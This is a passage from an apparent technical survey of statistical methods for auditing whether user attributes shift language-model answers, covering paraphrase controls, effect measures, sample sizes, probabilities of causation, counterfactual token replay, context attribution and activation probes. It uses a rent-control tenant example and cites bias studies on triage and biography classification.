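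Only 5 of the 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing after correction for multiple testing. All five involved colourful language and the smaller model, and none involved gender. Overly heavy paraphrases don't explain the gender result, since 196 of the 200 paraphrases for the gender edits matched their target size. The colourful edits were harder to match because they typically altered about half the tokens. Many of their paraphrases changed too little, which makes the five positive results somewhat less secure. The figure of 5 in 120 is also less decisive than it sounds, because the five measures were all taken on the same answers and 100 cases are too few to reveal small effects.

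The researchers also compared the effect of each edit with sampling noise alone, drawing ten answers to each prompt. The effect exceeded sampling noise in 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it did not exceed the effect of paraphrasing. Repeating the unchanged prompt is therefore not a sufficient control when an edit also changes the wording. It is uncertain how much of the drop from 14 to 2 is due to wording, because the two analyses used different statistics and the paraphrase test was more demanding.

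### Three measures of difference

Suppose a model answers yes or no to whether rent control is a good policy, and an investigator then adds to the profile that the user, a tenant, supports it. The simplest measure of the effect is the flip rate, the share of such questions on which the model's answer changes.

Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares the probabilities behind the answers. Let $P(k)$ and $Q(k)$ be the probabilities of option $k$ before and after the edit, and let $M(k)$ be their average. Then

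$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac12 \sum_k P(k)\log_2\frac{P(k)}{M(k)} + \tfrac12 \sum_k Q(k)\log_2\frac{Q(k)}{M(k)}.$$

It is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no option in common.

The signed regression coefficient records direction. For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the log-odds of yes, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. Let $d_i$ be $+1$ if the edit turns an opponent of rent control into a supporter and $-1$ if it does the reverse. The regression is $\Delta_i = \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$, where $\varepsilon_i$ is the variation that the attribute does not explain. Since $d_i^2 = 1$, the estimate is simply an average:

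$$\hat\beta = \frac1N\sum_i d_i\,\Delta_i.$$

A positive value means that answers tend to move towards the user's view. In the invented cases below, every edit makes the user a supporter.

| What happens to the answers | Flip rate | Average JSD | Signed coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probability of yes falls from 95% to 85% on every question | 0 | 0.021 | −1.21 |
| It rises from 40% to 60% on half the questions and falls from 60% to 40% on the rest | 100% | 0.029 | 0 |
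| It stays the same, but the explanation omits the effect on housing supply | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flip rate misses any shift that doesn't change the most likely answer. JSD registers the shift but would be the same if the probability had risen from 85% to 95%, so it doesn't show whether the model moved toward the user's view or away from it. The signed coefficient misses effects in opposite directions that cancel out. None of the three detects the omission in the last row, because the investigator applied them only to the verdict.

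*FinPersona-Bench* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated financial agent received a reminder of its assigned persona at every step. The placebo was regulatory boilerplate of the same length in the same position. Within each persona, the reminders changed behaviour about ten times as much as the placebo did. Pooled over three personas, however, the reminders did not differ significantly from the placebo (p = 0.72), because the personas pushed the agent in opposite directions and their effects cancelled out.

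Yang and colleagues found the reverse pattern when two Qwen3 models chose between "professor" and "nurse" for 4,472 short biographies: swapping the gender shifted the log-odds in a clear direction but flipped hardly any answers. For the 32-billion-parameter model, the swap flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, or about 30 biographies. But the signed coefficient was −0.49, so making a biography female lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about half a unit on average. That is enough to cut a 50% probability of "professor" to 38%. The model's probabilities were seldom near 50%, since the log-odds had a standard deviation of roughly 15 to 20, so the gender bias was real and consistent but rarely changed the answer in this easy task.

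In simulations, Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) detected moderate effects far better than the flip rate did. But calculating it requires the model's probabilities for a fixed set of options. Developers of closed models such as Claude do not provide these, and the probability of the next token means little when the answer is an essay.

### Small effects that point the same way

A serious objection to the paraphrase baseline is that an attribute might change answers no more than rewording does, but always in the same direction. Over many users, the effects of random rewording would largely cancel out, but the attribute's effect would not. If a profile raised the chance of a favourable answer from 50% to 52%, no single user could notice, but a million such users would receive about 20,000 more favourable answers.

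A patient's gender can shift a model's ratings in one direction while barely changing how often the ratings differ between two versions of a case. Young and Matthews compared DeepSeek's triage ratings for 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's name and gender. The ratings differed in 12.0% of pairs, almost the same as the 11.9% with names, ages and genders removed. But when they differed, DeepSeek rated the woman as less urgent 2.15 times as often as the man (about 765 pairs against 355). With the details removed, the ratio was 1.00. Replacing a name with another of the same gender changed 9.9% of ratings, with a ratio of 1.02.

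The net disadvantage to women was about 410 pairs, or 4.4% of the total. Nemotron changed its rating far more often, in 43.8% of pairs, but the changes nearly canceled out, leaving a net disadvantage to men of about 170 pairs, or 1.8%. Ranking the two models by flip rate would put Nemotron first, even though the other model had the larger consistent bias.

If a paraphrase test measures only how much answers move, passing it shows that a model is not unusually sensitive to an attribute, but not that the attribute has no systematic effect. Yang and colleagues' reanalysis of DiscrimEval, a set of 70 decision scenarios, has this weakness. On Llama 3.1 70B, describing a person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of a yes decision by 1.00 on average. None of the 14 demographic contrasts, including this one, had a significantly larger effect than paraphrasing, but the tests ignored direction.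 If the paraphrases moved the log-odds up and down about equally, a test that accounted for direction might have given a different result.

A consistent shift in one direction is not enough to show that a personal detail mattered, because harmless edits can cause one too. Yang and colleagues repeated a study in which GPT-2 Large decided whether to give patients pain treatment. Changing the patient's race or gender significantly shifted the average probability of refusal in 13 of 28 comparisons before correction for multiple tests, while paraphrasing did so in all 28. An investigator should therefore compare the signed effect of changing the attribute with that of a placebo edit, such as a paraphrase.

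Making the swap in both directions also helps separate the attribute's effect from the effect of editing the prompt. Suppose any edit adds a constant $c$ to the log-odds, whatever it says, so that $\Delta_i = c + \beta d_i + \varepsilon_i$. If half the edits turn opponents into supporters and half do the reverse, $c$ cancels out of $\hat\beta$. Averaging over many questions and wordings then reduces the random part. For example, if rewording moves the log-odds by about 5 units in a random direction and the attribute adds 0.5, a single comparison can't distinguish the two. Averaged over 4,472 comparisons, the random part shrinks to about $5/\sqrt{4472} \approx 0.07$, well below the attribute's effect.

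### Comparing whole answers

The tenant asked for an explanation, which has no fixed set of options. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a test for free text that needs no access to the model's internals. Applied to the tenant, it has four steps:

1. Draw $k$ answers without the profile and $k$ answers with it.
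2. Use an embedding model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compute the similarity of pairs of answers. One set of similarities, $P_0$, comes from pairs of answers without the profile. The other, $P_1$, comes from pairs with one answer of each kind. With $k = 20$, these sets contain 190 and 400 similarities.
3. Measure how far apart the two sets are, for example with JSD. Call the result $T$.
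4. Pool the $2k$ answers, divide them at random into two new groups of $k$, and recompute $T$. Repeat this $B$ times and count the number of times, $c$, that the shuffled value is at least as large as the original.

The p-value is

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + c}{1 + B}.$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles match or exceed the original value, $\hat p = 0.013$. If the profile has no effect, the labels "with profile" and "without profile" are arbitrary, and shuffling them should make no difference. The test shuffles the answers instead of the similarities because similarities that share an answer are not independent. The test requires no further calls to the model.

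Rauba and colleagues tried the test on a healthcare question preceded by an instruction such as "Act as a doctor". The instruction changes the model's role rather than the user's details, but the procedure is the same. For GPT-4, "comedian" and "NeurIPS reviewer" (a reviewer for a machine-learning conference) produced a significant shift, but "child", "robot from the future" and the four medical roles did not. $T$ was 0.22 for the doctor and 0.32 for the comedian. Two finite samples almost always differ somewhat, even when they come from the same distribution, so a $T$ of 0.22 is not by itself evidence of a shift.

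Whether an effect was significant also depended on the embedding model and the distance measure. With OpenAI's Ada embeddings, no medical role had a significant effect in one comparison, but with each of three other embedding models, all four did. Changing the distance measure from JSD to energy distance had the same result. Rauba and colleagues therefore take a non-significant result to mean that no shift was detectable under the chosen similarity measure. This limitation is important for the tenant because two essays on rent control may have almost identical embeddings when they cover the same subject, even if one is noticeably warmer.

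The test can also miss a change because of the pairs chosen in step 2. Suppose half of the stranger's answers open with the benefits of rent control, the other half all open another way, and similarity depends only on whether two answers open the same way. Two of the stranger's answers then match half the time. An answer from the tenant and one from the stranger also match half the time, even if all of the tenant's answers open with the benefits, so the test misses the change. Running it again with the tenant's answers as the reference set would reveal the change, because those answers always match one another.

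### Negative and positive controls

An investigator also needs to know whether a measure responds to important changes but not to irrelevant ones. Yang and colleagues checked their method with the question "Is this patient male?" Swapping the patient's gender changed the smaller Llama model's answer in 87% of cases, as it should. Making the patient a year older had barely more effect than paraphrasing.

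*DRIFTLENS* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses similar controls to study how user attributes affect a model's stated reasoning. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to ask a new neighbour if her African children were adopted. The model answers yes when it has no user profile, and no when the profile reads "I describe myself as conventionally attractive". One pair of answers is weak evidence, so the study measures changes across a benchmark of 422 questions, selected to have no objectively correct answer and no logical connection to the user's attributes.

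The models wrote out their reasoning in steps, and another model, Qwen3-235B, assigned each step to one of 11 categories of value. Two measures then compared the sequence of categories with and without the profile. One, based on dynamic time warping, aligns the two sequences and counts the mismatches, adjusting for length. The other combines differences in order with differences in how often each category appears. Higher scores on either mean more "drift" from the reasoning the model gave without a profile.

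The negative control was meaningless text, such as spaces, punctuation or "Uh,", and the positive control was major life events, such as bereavement, serious illness or job loss. On the first measure, meaningless text raised drift in Claude Sonnet 4.6 by 11.3% above the noise floor, which was not significant, while life events raised it by 77.8%. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 2.0% and 23.2%. The researchers reported these checks for only these two of their four models.

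They then tested ten categories of user attribute, including age, occupation, education, disability and sexual orientation. Every category raised drift significantly in every model. The effect size $d$ is the increase in average drift divided by the standard deviation of drift. On the second measure, it ranged from 0.77 to 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 0.75 to 0.98 for Qwen3-4B, from 0.35 to 0.49 for GPT-OSS-120B and from 0.37 to 0.49 for DeepSeek-R1. If drift follows a bell curve with the same spread in both conditions, an answer with the attribute drifts more than one without it in about 60% of comparisons when $d$ is 0.35 and about 76% when $d$ is 0.98.

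The combination of negative and positive controls is worth copying, but the negative control is too weak. It adds a few characters, while the attributes add about a sentence and the life events a paragraph, so drift increases with the length of the added text as well as with its personal significance. Even bland attributes such as "I look very average" belong to categories that raised drift, so part of the effect may come from adding any sentence about the user. A neutral sentence of the same length would test this, as the boilerplate did in *FinPersona-Bench*. The drift scores also have no sign, so they cannot show whether the reasoning moved towards what the user wanted to hear.

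### How many answers a test needs

The power of a test is the probability that it will detect an effect that exists. Suppose 50% of the stranger's answers favour rent control and the true figure for the tenant is 55%. To detect this shift with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of answers needed in each condition is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.50 \times 0.50 + 0.55 \times 0.45\,]}{(0.55 - 0.50)^2} \approx 1{,}560.$$

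The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the desired power. Because the size of the shift is squared in the denominator, smaller shifts require many more answers to detect. Detecting a shift from 50% to 60% takes about 385 answers per condition, while detecting a shift from 50% to 51% takes about 39,000.

Testing more attributes requires more answers per condition, because each additional test adds a chance of a false alarm. An investigator who tests 20 irrelevant attributes independently at the 5% level has a $1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$ chance of at least one false alarm. Rauba and colleagues suggest the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 attributes, the threshold falls to 0.25%, and detecting the shift from 50% to 55% takes about 2,970 answers per condition instead of 1,560.

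If all these answers come from the same prompt, the conclusion applies only to that prompt. To generalize, an investigator must also sample many questions, because more answers to one question can't show how the effect varies across others. Fang and colleagues accounted for this variation by resampling whole questions rather than individual answers when they calculated their confidence intervals.

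A hundred answers per condition were enough to detect the earlier gap between 70% and 40%, but the same sample has only about an 11% chance of detecting a shift from 50% to 55%. A non-significant result therefore provides almost no evidence about whether a shift that small exists. Showing that any shift is too small to matter requires an equivalence test, with a stated limit on what counts as small.

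## Tracing a single answer to its causes

Suppose the tenant asks an assistant whether rent control is good policy, and the assistant agrees with the tenant that it is. The tenant wants to know whether the assistant would have disagreed without the profile. An investigator reruns the prompt many times and finds that the assistant agrees 80% of the time with the profile and 60% of the time without it. The profile clearly makes agreement more likely, but the chance that this particular agreement depended on the profile could be anywhere from 25% to 50%, and further reruns would not narrow that range.

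### Why the rates leave a range

The tenant is asking about what Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call the probability of necessity (PN). It is the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a cause, given that both did occur. Here,

$$\text{PN} = P(\text{disagrees without the profile} \mid \text{had the profile and agreed}).$$

To see where the range comes from, suppose each run uses a fixed set of random numbers that determines what the model would answer with the profile and without it. Each run then falls into one of four cells.

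| | Agrees without profile | Disagrees without profile | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with profile | $a$ | $b$ | 80% |
| Disagrees with profile | $c$ | $d$ | 20% |
| Total | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The investigator can estimate the totals but not the four cells, because each run either includes the profile or leaves it out. The answers that depended on the profile are in cell $b$. This cell must hold at least 20% of runs, since 80% agree with the profile and at most 60% can also agree without it. It can hold at most 40%, since only 40% of runs disagree without the profile. Dividing by the 80% that agreed gives a PN between 25% and 50%. In general, if the model agrees at rate $p$ with the profile and $q$ without it,

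$$\frac{\max(0,\; p-q)}{p} \;\le\; \text{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min(p,\; 1-q)}{p}.$$

Tian and Pearl prove that nobody can tighten these bounds without further assumptions. The bounds assume that nothing affects both the presence of the profile and how the model would respond to it, which is true when the investigator decides which runs get the profile. PN equals the lower bound only if $c = 0$, meaning that the profile never turns an agreement into a disagreement. This assumption, which Tian and Pearl call monotonicity, is doubtful here because personal details can also make a model more critical, as Kelley and Riedl found for requests for advice.

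The range can be wide. In the earlier example, 70% of answers with the profile opened with the benefits of rent control, compared with 40% without it. PN is then between 43% and 86%, so we can't tell from the rates whether the profile more likely than not made the difference. Courts have often held a party responsible when exposure more than doubles the rate of a harm, which guarantees a PN above 50%, but here the rate rose by a factor of only 1.75.

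If the model agrees half the time whether or not it has the profile, PN can be anything from 0 to 100%. A model can therefore be counterfactually invariant, with identical distributions of answers, even though every agreement depended on the profile. The range is narrow only when the model would nearly always have agreed anyway. For example, if it agrees 99% of the time when it has the profile and 98% when it doesn't, PN is between about 1% and 2%.

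The rates also have to come from the tenant's own prompt. Averages over many models and questions, like those Bhattacharjee and colleagues report, can badly mislead someone asking about one answer. Suppose that on half of all questions the model always agrees, with or without the profile, and on the other half it agrees 60% of the time when it has the profile and 20% when it doesn't. The averages are again 80% with the profile and 60% without, but PN is zero for the first half of the questions and between 67% and 100% for the second.

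Agreement also comes in degrees. *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) derives bounds for ordered outcomes, such as a five-point rating of how favourable an answer is. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how knowing part of the causal structure can tighten the bounds. For a language model, the obvious structure to examine is the sampler, the program that uses random numbers to choose each token.

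### Replaying the random numbers

An investigator who wants a single figure has to decide what to keep the same when removing the profile. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep the random numbers the same. Their sampler uses the Gumbel-max method. At each step, it takes the logarithm of every token's probability, adds a separate random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, and picks the token with the highest total. This method selects each token with exactly the probability the model gave it. The program saves the state of its random-number generator at each step so that it can reuse the same random numbers after the text has changed.

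*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) presents a version for answers whose noise wasn't saved. It draws noise values that would have made the model choose each observed token, then reuses them. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) applies recovered noise to student writing, changing the target score in the prompt while keeping the new text similar to the original. All these methods need the model's scores for every possible token, so they can't be used with most commercial models.

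Suppose the tenant's model only has to choose between "agree" and "disagree", with noise values $G_A$ and $G_D$. With the profile, it agrees when

$$\log 0.8 + G_A > \log 0.2 + G_D, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad G_D - G_A < \log 4.$$

Without the profile, the model agrees when $G_D - G_A < \log 1.5$. Since $\log 1.5$ is less than $\log 4$, any noise that produces agreement without the profile also produces it with the profile. Cell $c$ is therefore empty, cell $b$ holds 20% of runs, and PN is $0.20/0.80 = 25\%$.

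This follows from a property called counterfactual stability. When the prompt changes, another token can replace the original one only if its probability has risen relative to the original token's. Removing the profile lowers the probability of "agree", so it can turn agreements into disagreements but not the reverse.

Other samplers have the same probabilities but give different values of PN.

| How the answer without the profile is chosen | Agreement with and without profile | PN |
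|---|---|---|
| Replay the same Gumbel noise | 80%, 60% | 25% |
| Draw fresh, independent random numbers | 80%, 60% | 40% |
| Reuse one random number $u$ between 0 and 1, agreeing if $u < 0.8$ with the profile and if $u > 0.4$ without it | 80%, 60% | 50% |

No experiment on the model's answers could tell these samplers apart, because they produce the same answers at the same rates. Ravfogel and colleagues say that experimental data cannot, in general, identify such counterfactuals. They justify the Gumbel method mainly by its match with a long-established model of how people choose between options. Chatzi and colleagues accept that other samplers would produce different counterfactuals, and also ran experiments with a standard sampler that lacks counterfactual stability.

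Inspecting the assistant's actual sampler would not fully solve the problem. The sampler's "random" numbers come from a deterministic program, so the developer could in principle reproduce them. But replacing the sampler with another that had the same probabilities could change the verdict on the tenant's answer, even though the model would treat its users exactly as before.

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that replay is only one of many choices, and that it is biased towards counterfactual answers close to the original. That bias is unhelpful for explaining an answer, because the aim is to find small changes to the prompt that would have produced a very different answer. He proposes running the changed prompt afresh, so that the original answer doesn't affect the counterfactual one. In the tenant's case, this gives a PN of 40%.

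The simpler approach also has a drawback. If the profile made no difference and the model agreed 60% of the time either way, a fresh run would still disagree 40% of the time, but this would be ordinary sampling variation, since a rerun of the unchanged prompt would disagree just as often. Gumbel replay would give zero, which better fits a profile that made no difference, but only because the method assumes that the noise carries over. An investigator without a good reason to prefer one sampler should report the full range of 25% to 50%.

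### What replay is good for

Replay can also reduce the number of pairs a swap test needs, and this use requires no assumption about what would have happened in a single case. With independent draws, the difference between the paired answers (1 for agree, 0 for disagree) has a variance of $0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.40$. With replayed noise, the difference is 1 in 20% of pairs and 0 in the rest, so its variance is $0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.16$. Replay therefore needs only 40% as many pairs to estimate the 20-point gap with the same precision.

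Chatzi and colleagues used replay to look for bias in census records that Llama 3 8B generated for 114 fictional people. They changed each person's sex partway through the record and regenerated the rest with the same noise. When they changed men to women, most incomes stayed the same or fell, and when they changed women to men, most stayed the same or rose. Comparing median incomes would have missed this effect, because the medians for the original men and women were identical.

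Long answers are harder to compare. In another test, the researchers changed a ship's captain in a story from "Lyra" to "Maeve". The replayed story at first matched the original word for word, but Maeve was later reunited with a lost love, while Lyra had ended up alone. The name affected the model's probabilities, but it would be odd to say that it explains every later difference, because once one token changes, the model continues from a different text. If the new version has an extra word, the saved noise also no longer lines up with the original words, because the method stores it by position. Ravfogel and colleagues similarly found that small differences in token choice quickly add up to large differences in meaning.

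### Original words with a new meaning

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that token-level replay favours the original wording even when its meaning has changed. The noise inferred from the original output makes the same tokens more likely in the new setting too. In the paper's example, an agent in a text adventure meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. In a second scene it meets a lion, and option 2 is to confront the animal. Replay raises the probability of option 2, although the agent's earlier choice suggests caution.

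The same thing could happen in a swap test on political views. Suppose the tenant's profile says they support rent control, they ask "Am I right about rent control?", and the model answers "Yes". If the investigator changes the profile to "opposes rent control", replay again makes "Yes" more likely, but "Yes" now means agreeing with the opposite view. An investigator who compared only the words would conclude that the profile had no effect.

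Pona and colleagues propose carrying over a chosen feature of the answer's meaning, such as caution, instead of the token. They tested this on 250 short biographies written by GPT-2 XL, altering the model to make its text more typical of biographies of women. The most probable profession in the new version differed from the original in 40% of cases with token-level replay, and in 4% when they carried over the profession.

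The 4% figure shows that the method preserves what its users tell it to preserve, but not that the resulting counterfactuals are more accurate. An investigator who told it to preserve "agrees with the user" would bias the counterfactuals toward answers that still agree, even though the investigator is trying to find out whether the answer would still agree.

### Scoring each part of the prompt

Context attribution measures how much each part of the input raised the probability of the answer the model gave, so it doesn't require working out what the model would have said instead. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) defines it as scoring each part of the context by its importance to the response. The paper distinguishes parts that cause a statement from parts that only support it, as a cited source would. If a model misreads a document and makes a false statement, the misread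 sentence caused the statement even though nothing in the document supports it.

The calculation doesn't require generating new answers. The model gives each token of the existing answer a probability, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to the log-probability of the whole answer. An investigator can then remove a line of the profile, run the same answer through the model again and see how far its log-probability falls.

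Leave-one-out attribution does this for each part separately. If $v(S)$ is the answer's log-probability when the context contains only the parts in the set $S$, and $N$ is the set of all the parts, then the score of part $i$ is

$$\text{LOO}_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}).$$

Leave-one-out works badly when two parts contain the same information. Suppose the tenant's profile contains the entries "supports rent control" and "is in favour of rent control", and the model writes "Rent control is an effective protection for tenants." The log-probability of this sentence is −2 with either entry or both, and −6 with neither. Having at least one entry therefore raises the sentence's probability from about 0.25% to 13.5%, a factor of $e^4 \approx 55$. But removing either entry alone doesn't change the log-probability, so leave-one-out gives each entry a score of $-2 - (-2) = 0$.

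Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, handle this case differently. They add the parts one at a time, record how much each raises the log-probability, and average over every possible order. If the first entry comes first, it raises the log-probability from −6 to −2, a gain of 4. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore

$$\tfrac12\,[-2 - (-6)] + \tfrac12\,[-2 - (-2)] = 2.$$

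The second entry also gets 2, and the two values sum to the full effect of 4.

The leave-one-out scores of 0 correctly predict what would happen if the tenant deleted one entry, but they are not evidence that the tenant's view of rent control played no part. The Shapley values of 2 reflect the view's influence, but 2 is not the effect of any deletion, since deleting one entry has an effect of 0 and deleting both has an effect of 4. A third entry with the same content would lower each Shapley value to 4/3, although the tenant's view would matter as much as before. To find out whether the view mattered at all, an investigator should remove together all the entries that reveal it.

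### Cheaper estimates

Exact Shapley values require the answer's log-probability for every possible subset of the parts. A profile with 20 entries has about a million subsets, so researchers use approximations.

ContextCite fits a simple model to a small number of random removals:

1. Divide the context into parts, usually sentences.
2. Choose random subsets, keeping or removing each part with equal probability.
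3. For each subset, compute the probability of the original answer and convert it to log-odds.
4. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from which parts are present. The weight on each part is its score.

The fit uses a technique called LASSO, which pushes most of the weights to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, so LASSO greatly reduces the number of removals needed. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough for a context of 98 sentences. A profile could be harder. If 20 entries each make an answer slightly warmer, a method designed for cases where only a few entries matter may miss most of the effect.

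With two entries, an ordinary linear fit to the log-probabilities of all four subsets gives each entry a weight of 2, the same as its Shapley value. The fit predicts −5 with neither entry, −3 with one and −1 with both, while the true values are −6, −2 and −2. A linear model cannot represent that the second entry adds nothing once the first is present.

ContextCite has to repeat its removals for every new answer. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, propose a method called AT2 that does most of the work in advance. A language model contains many components called attention heads. As the model writes each token, every head assigns weights to the earlier tokens, which control how much information it takes from each. Simply averaging these weights gives good attributions for some models and poor ones for others, because many heads have little to do with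 the content of the answer. AT2 learns how much to trust each head. If $A_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ pays to part $s$ while the model writes the answer, the score of that part is

$$\sum_{\ell,h} \theta_{\ell h}\, A_{\ell h}(s).$$

AT2 fits the coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$ to predict the effects of 32 random removals on each of 2,000 training examples. This takes about as much computation as running the model 64,000 times, but scoring a new answer then takes less than half the time of a single run. In tests on news articles, question answering and reasoning problems, AT2 was about as accurate as methods that use many removals per answer. An auditor who wants to use AT2 on stored profiles would first need to check that its learned coefficients work there too.

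### How researchers score the scores

One of the two main measures for judging attribution methods is the top-$k$ log-probability drop. It removes the $k$ parts with the highest scores and records how far the answer's log-probability falls. A larger drop means the method found more influential parts.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) measures how well a method's scores predict the effects of random removals. For each random subset, the scores of the remaining parts are added up. The LDS is the rank correlation between these sums and the actual probabilities of the answer. An LDS of 1 means the method ranked every subset correctly.

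The duplicate entries show that the choice of measure can change which method scores better. Suppose a third entry, "has two children", raises the log-probability by 0.1. Leave-one-out ranks this entry first, and removing it produces a drop of 0.1. Shapley values rank one of the duplicates first, and removing it produces no drop. The top-1 measure therefore gives leave-one-out the better score, even though that method missed the important information. With $k=2$, the result reverses. Shapley values pick both duplicates, for a drop of 4, while leave-one-out picks the third entry and one duplicate, for a drop of 0.1.

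Shapley values also do better on the LDS here. With only the two duplicates, the Shapley sums for the four subsets are 0, 2, 2 and 4, and their rank correlation with the true probabilities is about 0.82. Leave-one-out predicts zero for every subset, so it cannot rank them.

Both measures use the effect of removing text as the ground truth. A high score therefore means that a method predicts this effect well, but not necessarily that it identifies everything about the user that shaped the answer.

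### Content the model already knows

Removing a passage may have no effect because the model already learned its content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, tested four attribution methods, including ContextCite, on three models. They took 1,987 multiple-choice cybersecurity questions from the WMDP benchmark and added six passages of context to each. Three came from documents they used to fine-tune the models, and three from documents the fine-tuned models had not seen.

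The researchers compared how each method ranked the passages before and after fine-tuning. The similarity between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.56, where 1 means identical. The researchers also adapted each method to guess whether a passage's content was already in the model's weights. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

The usual accuracy measures did not reveal this problem. ContextCite's LDS ranged from 0.77 to 0.97 on three standard datasets. These high scores are unsurprising because ContextCite learns from random removals and the LDS tests it on the same kind of removals.

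Trinh and colleagues also found redundancy like that of the two profile entries. When Qwen3-32B was given only the passage that ContextCite ranked highest, it achieved 57% of the accuracy gain it got from the full context. Removing that passage from the full context lost only 7% of the gain, evidently because the other passages or the model's own knowledge could make up for its absence.

The researchers treat it as a failure when a helpful passage gets a low score because the model already knows its content. Whether this is a failure depends on the question being asked. If the model would have praised rent control to anyone, the tenant's profile did not cause the praise, and a low score is correct. But the low score can mislead when the model has learned something about the tenant. Suppose a developer has trained an adapter on the tenant's past chats, as some personalization systems do. Deleting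 "supports rent control" from the profile might then leave the answer unchanged, because the adapter already reflects that view. The low score would be correct for the profile, but the answer would still depend on the user.

### What removal misses

Even an accurate attribution score covers only the parts that the investigator chose to remove. ContextCite divides up the context and leaves the question unchanged. If the tenant asks "Will rent control stop my landlord raising the rent?", ContextCite doesn't score the words "my landlord", even though they reveal that the user is a tenant. AT2's definition lets an investigator score parts of the question as well. But removing "my landlord" may change what the user is asking, so a fall in the answer's probability would not necessarily show that the model tailored its answer to the user.

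Holding the answer fixed can also hide a profile's influence. To score a single statement, ContextCite calculates its probability given everything the model wrote before it. Suppose the profile led the model to open with "Rent control protects tenants", and the next sentence follows from that opening. The second sentence may be just as likely without the profile, because the opening is still there. The profile's score for that sentence would then be near zero, even though the profile led to the argument. Scoring the whole answer avoids this problem. AT2 can also score the model's written reasoning as a possible cause of its final answer, but an investigator would then have to trace the reasoning back to the profile.

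A whole-answer score measures exact wording instead of content. If the answer includes the phrase "as a renter", removing the profile could make the text far less likely even if the model would have given the same advice without it. The effect of removing the profile also needs to be compared with the effect of deleting a neutral line of similar length.

Omissions get no score, because attribution only scores text that appears in the answer. If the tenant's answer leaves out the effect of rent control on housing supply, an investigator who suspects the profile is the cause can write the missing sentence and calculate its probability at the same point in the answer with and without the profile. A much lower probability with the profile would suggest that the profile contributed to the omission. But the investigator has to think of the missing sentence, and the model might have made the same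 point in other words or elsewhere in the answer.

Details stored in the weights are the hardest to trace, because there is no text to remove. Yu, Xing and colleagues point out in *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) that an answer recalled from training can look exactly like one read from the context. They compared the internal states of nine models with and without a passage, to see whether the difference revealed which passages the models had seen in training. Their method scored a randomly chosen seen passage above an unseen one 71% to 95% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% for the best methods based on the probability of the passage's text and 50% for chance. They stress that this does not establish the source of any individual answer, because a model that has seen a passage in training may still be reading it from the context.

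## Reading user attributes from the model's activations

A personal detail can affect a model's answer only by changing the model's activations. An investigator who has the model's weights can therefore search the activations for an attribute, such as a tenant's support for rent control, even if it isn't stated in the prompt. The usual tool is a linear probe, which predicts the attribute from a weighted sum of the activations. Even if a probe finds the attribute, it takes further experiments to show that the answer depended on it.

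### How to train a probe

To build a probe for views on rent control, an investigator would follow four steps:

1. Collect conversations with supporters and opponents of rent control, and label each one.
2. Run the model on each conversation and save the activations at one layer and one token position, often the last token before the answer. In Llama 3.1 8B, this gives a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers.
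3. Find the weights $w$ and constant $b$ that make the following formula fit the labels as closely as possible:

$$P(\text{supporter} \mid h) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}.$$

4. Test the probe on conversations left out of step 3.

Investigators usually repeat this at many layers, because an attribute may be easy to read at one and not at another.

The test in step 4 is essential, because a probe with 4,096 weights can fit almost any labels on a thousand conversations, even random ones. The held-out conversations should also differ in wording from the training conversations. If most of the supporters wrote "greedy landlords" in both sets, the probe could pass by learning that phrase.

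A control task checks for this kind of memorization. The investigator picks a telltale word in each conversation and gives every such word a random label, for example A for "landlord" and B for "deposit". Because the labels are random, a probe can predict them in new text only by recognizing the words. If a probe is 95% accurate on real views and 90% accurate on the random labels, word recognition could explain most of its success. That explanation is much less likely if the probe is only 50% accurate on the random labels.

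### What the user's words give away

In 2024, researchers used probes to build a dashboard that showed people what the chatbot Llama-2-Chat-13B appeared to infer about their age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. The probes were 91% to 98% accurate. In a talk on this work, Viegas (2024), one of the dashboard's designers, asked whether such a probe captures attributes of users or only of their words. If a probe labels someone wealthy after the message "I own a Rolls-Royce", it may have detected the model's inference about the person, or only the name of an expensive car.

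*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) trained a classifier on the same conversations using only the frequencies of words and short letter sequences, without any language model. Given just the user's messages, this classifier was also 91% to 98% accurate. The conversations were full of clues because language models had written them while playing users with particular attributes. The paper concludes that the dashboard's accuracy figures can't show whether the model had an internal picture of its user. An auditor should therefore report a probe's accuracy alongside that of a text-only classifier.

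### Stereotypes and stated identities

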